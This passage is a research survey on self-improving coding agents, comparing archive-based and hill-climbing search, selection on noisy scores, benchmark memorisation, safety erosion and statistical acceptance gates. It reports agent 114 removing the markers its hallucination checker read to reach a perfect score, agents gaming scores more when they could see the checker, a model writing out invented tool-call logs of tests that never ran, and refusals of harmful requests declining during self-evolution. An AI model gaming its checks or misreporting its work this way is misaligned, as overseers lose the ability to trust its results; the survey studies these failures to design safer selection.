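- Tree search directs its attempts towards promising branches of a single tree.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population and picks parents through small contests between its members.

No method was best on every task. Beam search often improved fastest at first. Evolutionary search was the most efficient on a ray tracer and a text-matching engine, where edits often crashed the program and the search could return to other versions in its population. On an encryption task, greedy search reached the highest final score, but beam search had the higher average.

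Yang and Cao then built a search that gives more evaluations to whichever hill climbers are still improving. A climber that gets stuck can restart from an archive of earlier programs. Scored relative to the best result on each task, this search averaged 0.780, compared with 0.718 for beam search. Picking the best of the four fixed methods for each task in hindsight would have given 0.784. The archive was one of five additions to the basic design, so the overall result doesn't show how much it contributed.

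### Experiments that favour archives

In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) report one of the clearer results in favour of archive search. Their coding agents write kernels, here meaning functions that measure how similar two inputs are. A statistical model uses them to predict values at new points. The system stores the kernels in a MAP-Elites archive and shows some of them to later agents.

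| Version | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.571 |
| Independent proposals, no archive | 0.617 |
| Archive, but only combinations of known kernels | 0.618 |

Each figure is an average over 12 searches. The full system beat the version without an archive in 11 of 12 paired searches, a statistically significant difference.

However, the version without an archive also lost the feedback from earlier attempts and the check for near-duplicates, and it kept only the best candidate from its final round. The full system could choose its final kernel from everything it had stored, which alone could produce a gap even if the archive never helped an agent write a better kernel. Suwandi and colleagues say the comparison tests these features together. The last row of the table also supports Gideoni and colleagues' point about search spaces, since restricting what the agents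 could write hurt performance as much as removing all these features.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that writes a different kind of kernel, a program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. The system stores every correct kernel for each of 235 problems. A language model controller reads this archive, chooses a parent and tells another agent what to try.

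Qu and colleagues compared this controller with a fixed formula for choosing parents. Both versions had an archive, so the experiment tests only the controller. When each version ran for 24 hours, the one with the controller did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When both made the same number of attempts, it did better on only 15.

The kernels' family trees give some evidence about the archive's value. On 75 of the 235 problems, the search reached its best kernel partly by building on a version at least 10% slower than the fastest one available at the time. In one case, the controller asked for a redesign of a kernel that ran 9.71 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. The first attempt ran at 1.52 times the baseline speed and the next at 7.10. A third agent then moved the redesigned part into the best kernel so far and reached 13.97, and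 a later descendant reached 27.36.

Chance could explain the dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage, but a drop from 9.71 to 1.52 is far too large for that. The slow kernel was a stepping stone, but it may not have been a necessary one. Although 93% of all the stored kernels descended from it, the best kernel from any other branch still reached 24.87. The agents also had to stop at their first correct kernel. With more time per attempt, one agent might have finished the redesign before the system measured it, and a hill climber could then have accepted it.

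### An archive that reduced variety

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, used an archive to supply examples rather than parents. A small language model wrote instructions for turning a passage of text into training data. It then trained on the data and answered questions about the passage without seeing it. In one version, the model saw the two best and two worst instructions so far.

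| Source of the instructions | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without an archive | 26.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Model with an archive | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |
| Best instruction written by people | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |

The archive seems to have helped the model recover from a bad start. In round 0, some of the model's instructions set the learning rate far too high. These became the archive's worst examples, and the model avoided the mistake afterwards.

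The archive also made the instructions more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of their wording rose from 0.81 to 0.98 with the archive and from 0.79 to about 0.92 without it. This archive did not reward instructions for being different. Cheong and colleagues suggest that explicit pressure for novelty, as in quality-diversity search, may be necessary.

The accuracy gain isn't clear evidence for archives either. Cheong and colleagues initially filled the archive with instructions from earlier work, and the top two never changed. The version without an archive didn't have these instructions in its prompt, so the difference may come from having good examples.

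### Why the results disagree

An archive is most useful when the score is deceptive, as in the maze where robots had to move away from the goal. Many of the mathematical problems may not be deceptive. If small changes to a packing of circles keep improving it, hill climbing is enough. Redesigning a graphics kernel is more like the maze, because a new approach often starts out slower than a polished old one.

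An archive doesn't help if the score is wrong. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to look for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. The search first converged on codes that store a lot of information but give no meaningful protection. The standard estimate had overstated their strength, which an exact calculation revealed in under a second.

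A stronger language model may need fewer stepping stones. In the three-version example, a model that writes the new tool and its instructions in one edit goes straight from A to C. Lehman and colleagues saw the same effect in their test with five bugs. Suwandi and colleagues found that replacing their three models with GPT-6 Astra increased the average improvement over a standard kernel from 3% to 8.3%. They did not test whether the archive still helped with the stronger model, so the archive may have mattered less.

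The amount of compute each evaluation takes also affects which method works best. When evaluations take little compute, a search without an archive can make up for its lack of memory by trying thousands of edits to one program. When they take a lot, that search can't try as many edits, but a search with an archive can't use many evaluations on poor parents either, which is the problem with the crowded archive in the earlier example.

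Few of these experiments include enough runs to detect small differences, and AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

### What carries over to self-modifying agents

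Gideoni and colleagues' scaffold experiment is the closest to self-modification, because the goal was to find a better agent. All the search methods chose scaffolds that did more than 10% worse on new questions than during the search. These scaffolds also did worse than a simple one that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The researchers scored each scaffold on 30 questions, three times each, which left a lot of room for luck whether or not the search used an archive.

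Hill Sampling would be harder to use. It needs hundreds of evaluations per round, and testing one Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so a round of 512 edits would cost about $179,000. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2026 cost of $0.10 per task, a round would still cost about $3,000. Hill Sampling also never retests its incumbent. This does little harm when the score is an exact property of a packing, but an agent with one lucky result could block real improvements for the rest of the search.

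The largest difference between program search and self-modifying agents is that an agent also writes the next change. Discarding a weak program loses only that program and its possible descendants, while discarding a weak agent may also lose one that is good at writing changes, since agents that solve fewer tasks sometimes have better descendants. But an archive that picks weak agents as parents may also leave the changes to agents that are bad at writing them. Results from program search cannot show which effect is larger. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, the system did better with its archive than without it, but the comparison used equal numbers of rounds, not equal spending.

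The lesson about search spaces probably carries over. Letting agents edit their own improvement procedure, as DGM-Hyperagents does, may matter more than refining the rule for choosing parents.

### An equal-budget experiment

To settle the question for self-modifying agents, researchers could start every search from the same agent, with the same models, prompts and editable parts. Each search would stop after spending the same amount on edits and tests together. Four versions would separate the main explanations:

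- The initial agent writes many independent rewrites of itself, and the search keeps the best.
- The search keeps one incumbent, accepts ties and retests any apparent improvement.
- Several such searches run side by side and share the budget.
- The search keeps an archive and can choose any working agent as a parent.

If the archive beat the independent rewrites but not the single incumbent, the benefit would come from building on earlier changes. If it beat the single incumbent but not the parallel searches, variety would explain the benefit, and the search would not need to return to weaker versions. The researchers would compare the final agents on tasks that none of the searches had used and plot progress against spending.

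This comparison would be affordable on Polyglot. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If that is typical, ten runs of each of the four versions would detect a true difference of 3 points about 80% of the time. Testing 80 agents on 60 exercises each costs about $400 per run, so testing for all 40 runs would cost about $16,000, less than the single SWE-bench run of the full system. The model calls used to write the edits would cost extra.

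The experiment should also include a task with a known local optimum, such as the robot task in which jumping scores higher than standing tall. If the archive won only on that task, it would be worth using when early improvements are likely to lead to a dead end. In other cases, a single incumbent would be the better choice because it needs fewer resources.

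## What goes wrong when test scores decide which changes survive?

Misleading test scores harm both searches that keep an archive of versions and searches that keep only one current version, because both rely on those scores. A version can score well by luck, or because the test measures something other than what its designers wanted. Selection can also change traits that no test measures.

### The luckiest agent looks best

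Suppose a search produces 80 agents that are all equally good, and each would solve 40% of all relevant tasks. The search tests every agent on 60 tasks. If each result is an independent draw, an agent solves 24 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of

√(60 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 3.8 tasks

or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking agent will therefore show about 55%, because 40 + 2.4 × 6.3 ≈ 55. On new tasks it would solve 40%, like all the others.

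| Agents | Tasks per agent | Average top score if all truly solve 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40% |
| 10 | 60 | 50% |
| 80 | 10 | 78% |
| 80 | 60 | 55% |
| 80 | 200 | 48% |
| 80 | 500 | 45% |

The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because real agents attempt the same tasks and find some easy and others impossible. Suppose every agent always solves 18 of the 60 tasks, never solves 30, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 12. The average is still 40%, but the best of 80 agents now scores about 47%.

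Luck also affects which agents the search builds on. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, an agent that scored 55% would get more than eight times the weight of one that scored 25%, if both had the same number of working children. The luckiest and unluckiest agents in the first example would differ by about that much, even though they are equally good.

Retesting the top-scoring agents on more tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in stages, removes most of the inflation in their scores. If an agent with a true success rate of 40% got lucky and solved 33 of the first 60 tasks, it would solve about 56 of 140 new ones. Zhang and colleagues score it on all 200 tasks together, so its score would be about 89 out of 200, or 44.5%. The extra 4.5 points come from including the first 60 tasks, where the agent's lucky results got it selected. Counting only the 140 new tasks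 would remove this bias for a single finalist, but picking the best of several finalists would add some back.

Luck of this kind cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score about 27% on 200 tasks, far below the 50% that the search reached. Luck is a more serious concern for small differences, such as the two tasks out of 60 that separated the Huxley-Gödel Machine from its predecessor.

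Held-out tasks, which the search never uses, give an unbiased score for the final agent. Because they are applied only after the search ends, they cannot stop it from building on agents that scored well by luck. Formal error control addresses that problem.

### A perfect score without a fix

More testing does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to repair a fault in its own agents.

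When the conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, the model's text listed six Django database tests as passing in a total of 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. Sakana AI explains that such invented logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

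To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A checker then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding such imitations and, if there were none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.

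In a search of 150 rounds, agent 96 achieved the second-highest score, 1.67, by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies for false claims of tool use, such as deleting a claim from the model's text if the tool had not run. These remedies reduced the false claims but did not eliminate them.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem of invented tool calls. It had stopped writing the markers that the checker looked for, although its instructions said not to change them. The checker therefore could not detect any tool calls the model was still inventing.

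The edit looks like routine tidying. It replaced the markers with a more structured record, and a comment in the code describes it that way. The search would have rewarded the edit whether it was a deliberate trick or a careless improvement, because it selected only on score. Held-out tasks would not have exposed the problem, since an agent without markers would get a perfect hallucination score on new tasks too.

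Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. They report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. Hiding it did not prevent gaming, because an agent could still edit the log that the code read.

The researchers found the cause in the agent's recorded lineage, which shows each change between parent and child. Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the problem quickly. But a lineage helps only if someone reads it, and people are more likely to investigate a perfect score after two edits than a small gain. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make agents' code too complex for people to understand.

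A Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function would fail in the same way. If its reward depended on the absence of markers, removing them would raise its expected reward, and a proof of the target theorem would be correct. It might be easier to prove that this helps than to prove that a real repair does, because the effect of removing markers on the checker follows mostly from the code, while a real repair depends on how the language model behaves. Schmidhuber's design prevents the program from overwriting its rewards, but agent 114 changed the evidence used to calculate its score without overwriting the score itself.

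Agents outside such experiments have also interfered with their own evaluations.

### Benchmarks the model has already seen

A coding score is also misleading if the model remembers the answers. OpenAI's audit found signs of this in every frontier model it tested on SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier results. Aleithan and colleagues found that 32.67% of successful fixes involved solutions already present in the issue text or comments. Liang and colleagues found that models could recall the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. Models can sometimes guess a path, so only the difference between the two rates points to memorisation of the benchmark itself.

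Researchers have developed more direct tests for memorisation. *Cross-Context Verification* compares answers from separate sessions, because a memorised solution should recur in the same form while real problem-solving should vary. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reveals an issue piece by piece, without showing the model any code, and checks whether the model can already name the affected files or describe the fix. Developers also screen their own results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in three versions of SWE-bench and excluded the suspect problems from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

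In a self-improvement loop, memorisation can also hide useful changes. If a model has memorised which file to edit, a better code-search tool will barely raise its score, even though the tool might help a lot on a company's private code.

Testing the final agent on the unused SWE-bench tasks would not show how much of its score comes from memorization, because those tasks are as public as the ones already used. Transfer to a different benchmark, such as the SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot, is better evidence. Polyglot is also public, but Zhang and colleagues consider it less likely to be in the models' training data.

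### Safety that nobody scores

A coding benchmark doesn't reward refusing a harmful request. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to such refusals when agents improve at something else. Two of their experiments changed only the scaffold, not the model's weights.

In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds collecting strategies from its attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the other, an automated search spent 20 rounds looking for a workflow that solved more programming exercises. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software. They also tried a simple remedy, prompting the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

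| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The evolved workflow generated three answers and combined them into one, a design that looked harmless. When the request was harmful, however, the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. The best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine also generates several solutions and picks one, though it chooses mainly by test results. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but their coding benchmarks did not test for it.

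Some newly written tools were also unsafe. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task followed by a similar one with a security risk. An agent might write a tool to unpack archive files, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite something outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

How far safety would fall over a long search is less clear. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% per generation would compound to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6. Measured losses have been less steady. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that the success rate of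 attacks on agents rose early on and then levelled off, although safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. The agents did not recover by themselves in either study.

### Making safety a condition of selection

Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the tests, and their hallucination experiment was a small attempt at this. Agent 114 shows the risk that agents could game the safety score too.

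Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had more success with tests that recorded a program's actions from outside the program. Their language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check a user's permission before acting, mainly to make them run more efficiently. One natural way to do this is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes. This change passed every initial test. Later, the researchers introduced permissions that someone else could withdraw without changing the token, so the edited program would keep acting after it had lost permission.

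Researchers ran 48 searches of this kind using the archive from OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. After the rules changed, some searches kept the old scores of stored programs, and others retested the programs.

| Scores used for stored programs | Unsafe final choices, main tests | Unsafe final choices, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| From before the change | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
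| Updated after the change | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

In all 22 unsafe cases, the archive already contained a correct program, but the unsafe one ranked higher on the old scores. An archive therefore keeps outdated evidence along with the programs that later improvements may build on. A proof could also become outdated if it relied on an axiom that permissions change only when the token does.

The same study also found an advantage to keeping old versions. Language models tried to repair 42 programs that had become unsafe. After six generations of editing the failed programs, 14 were still unsafe. When the models started from the original safe program, only one was still unsafe. The benefit varied between models and was smaller for stronger ones.

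Safety checks did not cancel out the gains. In a separate set of searches, programs that had to pass the full tests from the start ended up fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. But the checks relied on a precise, human-written definition of an authorised action, and the study assumes that the checks were correct within the conditions tested. Few safety properties of a general coding agent are so easy to define. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) considers it an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve a safety property without human input.

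### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a broader argument about selection. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and whatever spreads best becomes common.

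A trait can spread in an ecosystem without anyone choosing it. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a simulation from more than 30 years ago in which small programs competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites that saved effort by using their neighbours' code to copy themselves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that imperfect attempts at control can make matters worse because they favour the variants that escape them. Antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria in this way.

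Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also see a danger in deliberate breeding. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that do not help them escape, such as milk yield, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or evade control.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is mainly a breeder scenario. People chose its benchmarks and wrote its rule for picking parents, and an agent produces a modified version only when the surrounding program selects it. The sandbox limits what an agent can do outside the search. Agents also have little to gain from resisting removal, because the archive never deletes a working version. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues similarly against the PNAS paper's suggestion that the system is edging closer to an ecosystem, pointing out that its selection pressures come from human-designed tests.

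Selection in the archive also favours code that is easy to modify, even if it scores no higher on the benchmark, because a branch grows only if its agents can produce working children. That trait is harmless, and the designers wanted it. In the DGM-Hyperagents trial that let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, people still controlled the benchmarks but no longer fully controlled which agents reproduced. In principle, an agent could write a rule that favoured its own descendants, though the agents in the trial wrote fairly conventional rules.

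Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour instead of understanding how they work. Such tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that did something disastrous on one task in 1,000 would have about an 82% chance of getting through 200 random tasks without doing it.

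Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this kind of selection carries some risk, but replies that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also notes that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. The chess comparison is weaker for coding agents, because they can run commands and change software, and an agent would need the same skills to interfere with its controls. A scaffold is easier to inspect than an animal's genes, because people can read the code and see what changed, but the model inside it remains hard to interpret.

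The two sides disagree most about how soon an ecosystem might emerge. Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI in the wild would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing it, but he sees no sign that current methods are close to producing it. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these experiments are evidence of replication, not evolution. An archive search inside a sandbox does not need AI systems that can copy themselves, because the surrounding program does the copying.

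Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities. For an archive search, such an assessment could record whether agents can start copies of themselves, change the rule for choosing parents, or alter the evidence used to score them. Agent 114 altered the evidence used to score it while people controlled both the benchmark and the copying.

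## How much of the lost guarantee can statistical testing restore?

A search that accepts changes based on raw scores will sometimes keep a change that scored well only by chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the formal proof that a Gödel machine requires with a statistical test that keeps this risk within a chosen limit for an entire run. If the limit is 5%, a Statistical Gödel Machine has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, however many changes it tries.

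### One error budget for the whole run

The machine keeps a single incumbent. Any search method can propose changes and screen them on a few tasks. The gate then works as follows:

1. The system picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the details of the test.
2. It sets aside an error allowance αₖ, where k is the number of the attempt.
3. It draws new tasks at random and runs both versions on each of them.
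4. If the difference in scores passes a test with a false-acceptance probability of at most αₖ, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
5. It records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed.

Running both versions on the same tasks prevents either from looking better because it got easier tasks. Drawing those tasks after the system has chosen the candidate matters just as much, because the search may have picked the candidate for a lucky score, and this order keeps that score out of the test.

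The allowances must add up to no more than the total budget δ. One suitable rule gives attempt k an allowance of αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)). With a budget of 5%, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the allowances of an endless run add up to exactly δ.

By the paper's main theorem, the probability of ever accepting a candidate whose true utility is no higher than the incumbent's is at most δ. The proof is short. Whatever happened before attempt k, a candidate that is no better passes with probability at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most α₁ + α₂ + …, which is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, which is important because each accepted change influences what the system proposes next.

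If the utility function stays the same, it follows that the incumbent never gets worse during the run, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is still weaker than the Gödel machine's guarantee, and it leaves a lot out:

- It does not guarantee progress. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance.
- It does not make the accepted changes globally optimal, because the test compares only the present scores of two versions. It would reject the logging edit, for example.
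- It covers only the average score on the chosen kind of task. A candidate can pass while becoming less safe in ways that the score ignores, or while failing disastrously on rare tasks.
- It depends on a part of the system that the agent cannot modify, which holds the scoring code, the test data and the record of the budget. A Gödel machine can rewrite even its proof searcher.

Agent 114, which removed the markers that its checker looked for, would have passed such a test easily.

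Designers can extend the test to other properties if they know how to measure them. The gate in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires strong evidence that at least one main measure has improved and that no protected measure has fallen by more than a set margin. If refusals of harmful requests were a protected measure, such a gate could have prevented the drop that Shao and colleagues observed. It would still miss some losses. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies how agents can lose redundant safeguards despite acceptance gates. If two checks both block a dangerous command, deleting one may change no test result, but the agent then depends entirely on the other.

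### Betting against "no improvement"

An ordinary significance test fixes the number of tasks in advance. If a gate checked the results after every task and stopped as soon as they were favourable, a pass by chance would be more likely. Wu and colleagues' gate can instead use e-values, which remain valid however often the system checks them.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a simple version. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate is better than the incumbent. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail don't count. On every other task, the gambler stakes half of the money on the candidate. The money grows by half if the candidate solved the task and halves if the incumbent did.

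A candidate that is no better wins at most half of these bets, so after each bet the gambler has on average at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 times the previous amount. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 units in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The gambler's money is the e-value, so a gate that accepts the candidate when the e-value reaches 20 has a false-acceptance probability of at most 5%, no matter when testing stops.

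Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. The coding agent with the new editing tool solved 20 of 60 tasks, while the incumbent solved 18. Suppose it solved 6 tasks that the incumbent failed, and failed 4 that the incumbent solved. The gambler would then have 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.71 units, less than at the start, so the gate would not accept the tool on this evidence.

In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the e-value has to reach 1/αₖ, which is 40 at the first attempt and 2,200 at the tenth. Reaching it with the same bets takes 10 wins in a row at the first attempt and 19 at the tenth.

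A gambler who makes large bets tends to miss small improvements. One who always stakes half of their money will lose money in the long run unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the bets. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues divide the starting money equally among four gamblers, who stake between 10% and 75% of their money on each bet, and add up the gamblers' holdings.

### The cost of detecting a small gain

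For a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is always sufficient:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here n is the number of paired tests, μ is the true gain and β is the probability of missing it. Suppose the candidate is truly 2 percentage points better and the designers want an 80% chance of accepting it, so μ = 0.02 and β = 0.2. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt has an allowance of 0.025, and the formula gives 5,000 × (1.921 + 1.269)², or about 51,000 paired tests.

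| True gain | Pairs at attempt 1 | Pairs at attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50,858 | 81,723 |
| 10 points | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| 30 points | 227 | 364 |

The number of pairs needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier attempts. Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs, while going from the first attempt to the tenth adds about 60%.

Each pair takes two agent runs, so deciding on one edit with 51,000 pairs would cost about $600,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of almost $6 per task. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's $0.10 per task, it would still cost about $10,000.

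More powerful tests need far fewer pairs. The formula allows for the largest possible variance in scores, but two versions of an agent usually get the same result on most tasks. Suppose they differ on 10% of tasks, with the candidate ahead on 6% and behind on 4%. By the usual normal approximation, a test that counts only those tasks needs about 2,000 pairs at the first attempt and 4,300 at the tenth.

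Even 2,000 is four times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gate can reuse tasks if it makes new random draws after choosing the candidate, but Wu and colleagues note that the guarantee then covers only the average score on that fixed pool. The agent could improve on the pool without improving on anything else.

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far a system with a reliable gate can improve.

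### What the Statistical Gödel Machine achieved

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a small problem where they could calculate the true utility of every version. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each one into intervals, and each modification changes the number of intervals. Utility is the share of curves for which the estimate is accurate enough. The researchers ran each gate 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run.

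| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final utility | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on 8 pairs only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test of each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine is the third of these gates. It made no false acceptances, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone and gained less than 2 points of utility. Separate tests at the 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. The experiment therefore supports confirming results on fresh data, but not setting an error budget for the whole run. When the researchers required more accurate estimates, screening alone also made no false acceptances, and it matched the utility of the statistical gates with less than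 a third of the evaluations the Statistical Gödel Machine used.

The total budget did reduce errors in a set of noisier simulations, where false acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate 5% tests. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it also blocked many useful changes. When even the best changes brought small gains, the total budget accepted 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests.

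Part of the problem was the limit of 512 observations per test. At the tenth attempt, the gate had a 4.6% chance of accepting a change that produced a gain of 0.10. No test with the same error allowance and number of observations could have had more than a 14.6% chance.

The researchers also tried the gate on an image classifier for ImageNet-100, a benchmark with 100 categories of photographs. After the initial training, they trained three copies further at different learning rates and submitted the best one to the gate. The gate accepted this candidate after 25,000 paired tests, in which only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the incumbent was right 954 times.

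Training then continued from the new incumbent. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development images, but on 25,000 new draws it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the gate rejected it. On images not used in either decision, the accepted change had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than its parent.

Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with about four hours for training. Fresh tests are clearly practical for an image classifier, even if they are not for most coding agents. But two decisions are too few to show how often the gate makes mistakes, and separate tests at the 5% level would have led to the same decisions.

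In the revised version of their October 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count their results on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task, as certified improvements. They found that the statistical bounds in their original graphs did not support the acceptances they had reported.

### Limiting errors per candidate

PACE applies its 5% limit to each candidate separately, so if a run tries 100 useless candidates, PACE may accept up to 5 of them on average. ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that evolved their own prompts, comparing it with a greedy gate that accepts any candidate with a higher score.

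In one experiment, one proposed change was a large improvement and many others made little difference. Of the changes that the greedy gate accepted, 30% to 42% were not improvements. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. In another experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false acceptances, while PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

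PACE also missed some real progress. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 points, the runs with PACE gained 14 points on average and the greedy runs gained all 18. Each result comes from only three to five runs.

An average can also hide tasks that a change has broken. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that compares the two versions task by task and penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains.

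### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a gate that limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. A change counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a set tolerance. In the main experiments, the tolerance was 10 points and the limit was 30%.

TRUST tests each candidate with an e-value, at an error level of

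αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (R + 1)

where Bₜ is the remaining budget, ρₜ is the fraction of it to spend in this round, and R is the number of changes accepted so far. A fixed maximum also applies. The test uses up only αₜ/(R + 1) of the budget. In a run of 30 rounds with a budget of 30%, an even split gives the first test a level of 1%. After four acceptances, the same share of the budget pays for a level of 5%. A language model can raise ρₜ for promising candidates and lower it for others, and the guarantee holds even if its judgement is poor.

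Later tests can be more lenient because one bad change among five accepted ones is only a fifth of the total. If R changes have already been accepted, a bad change adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad changes, and it passes with probability at most αₜ. Its expected contribution is therefore at most αₜ/(R + 1), the amount of the budget that the test uses, and these amounts never add up to more than the budget.

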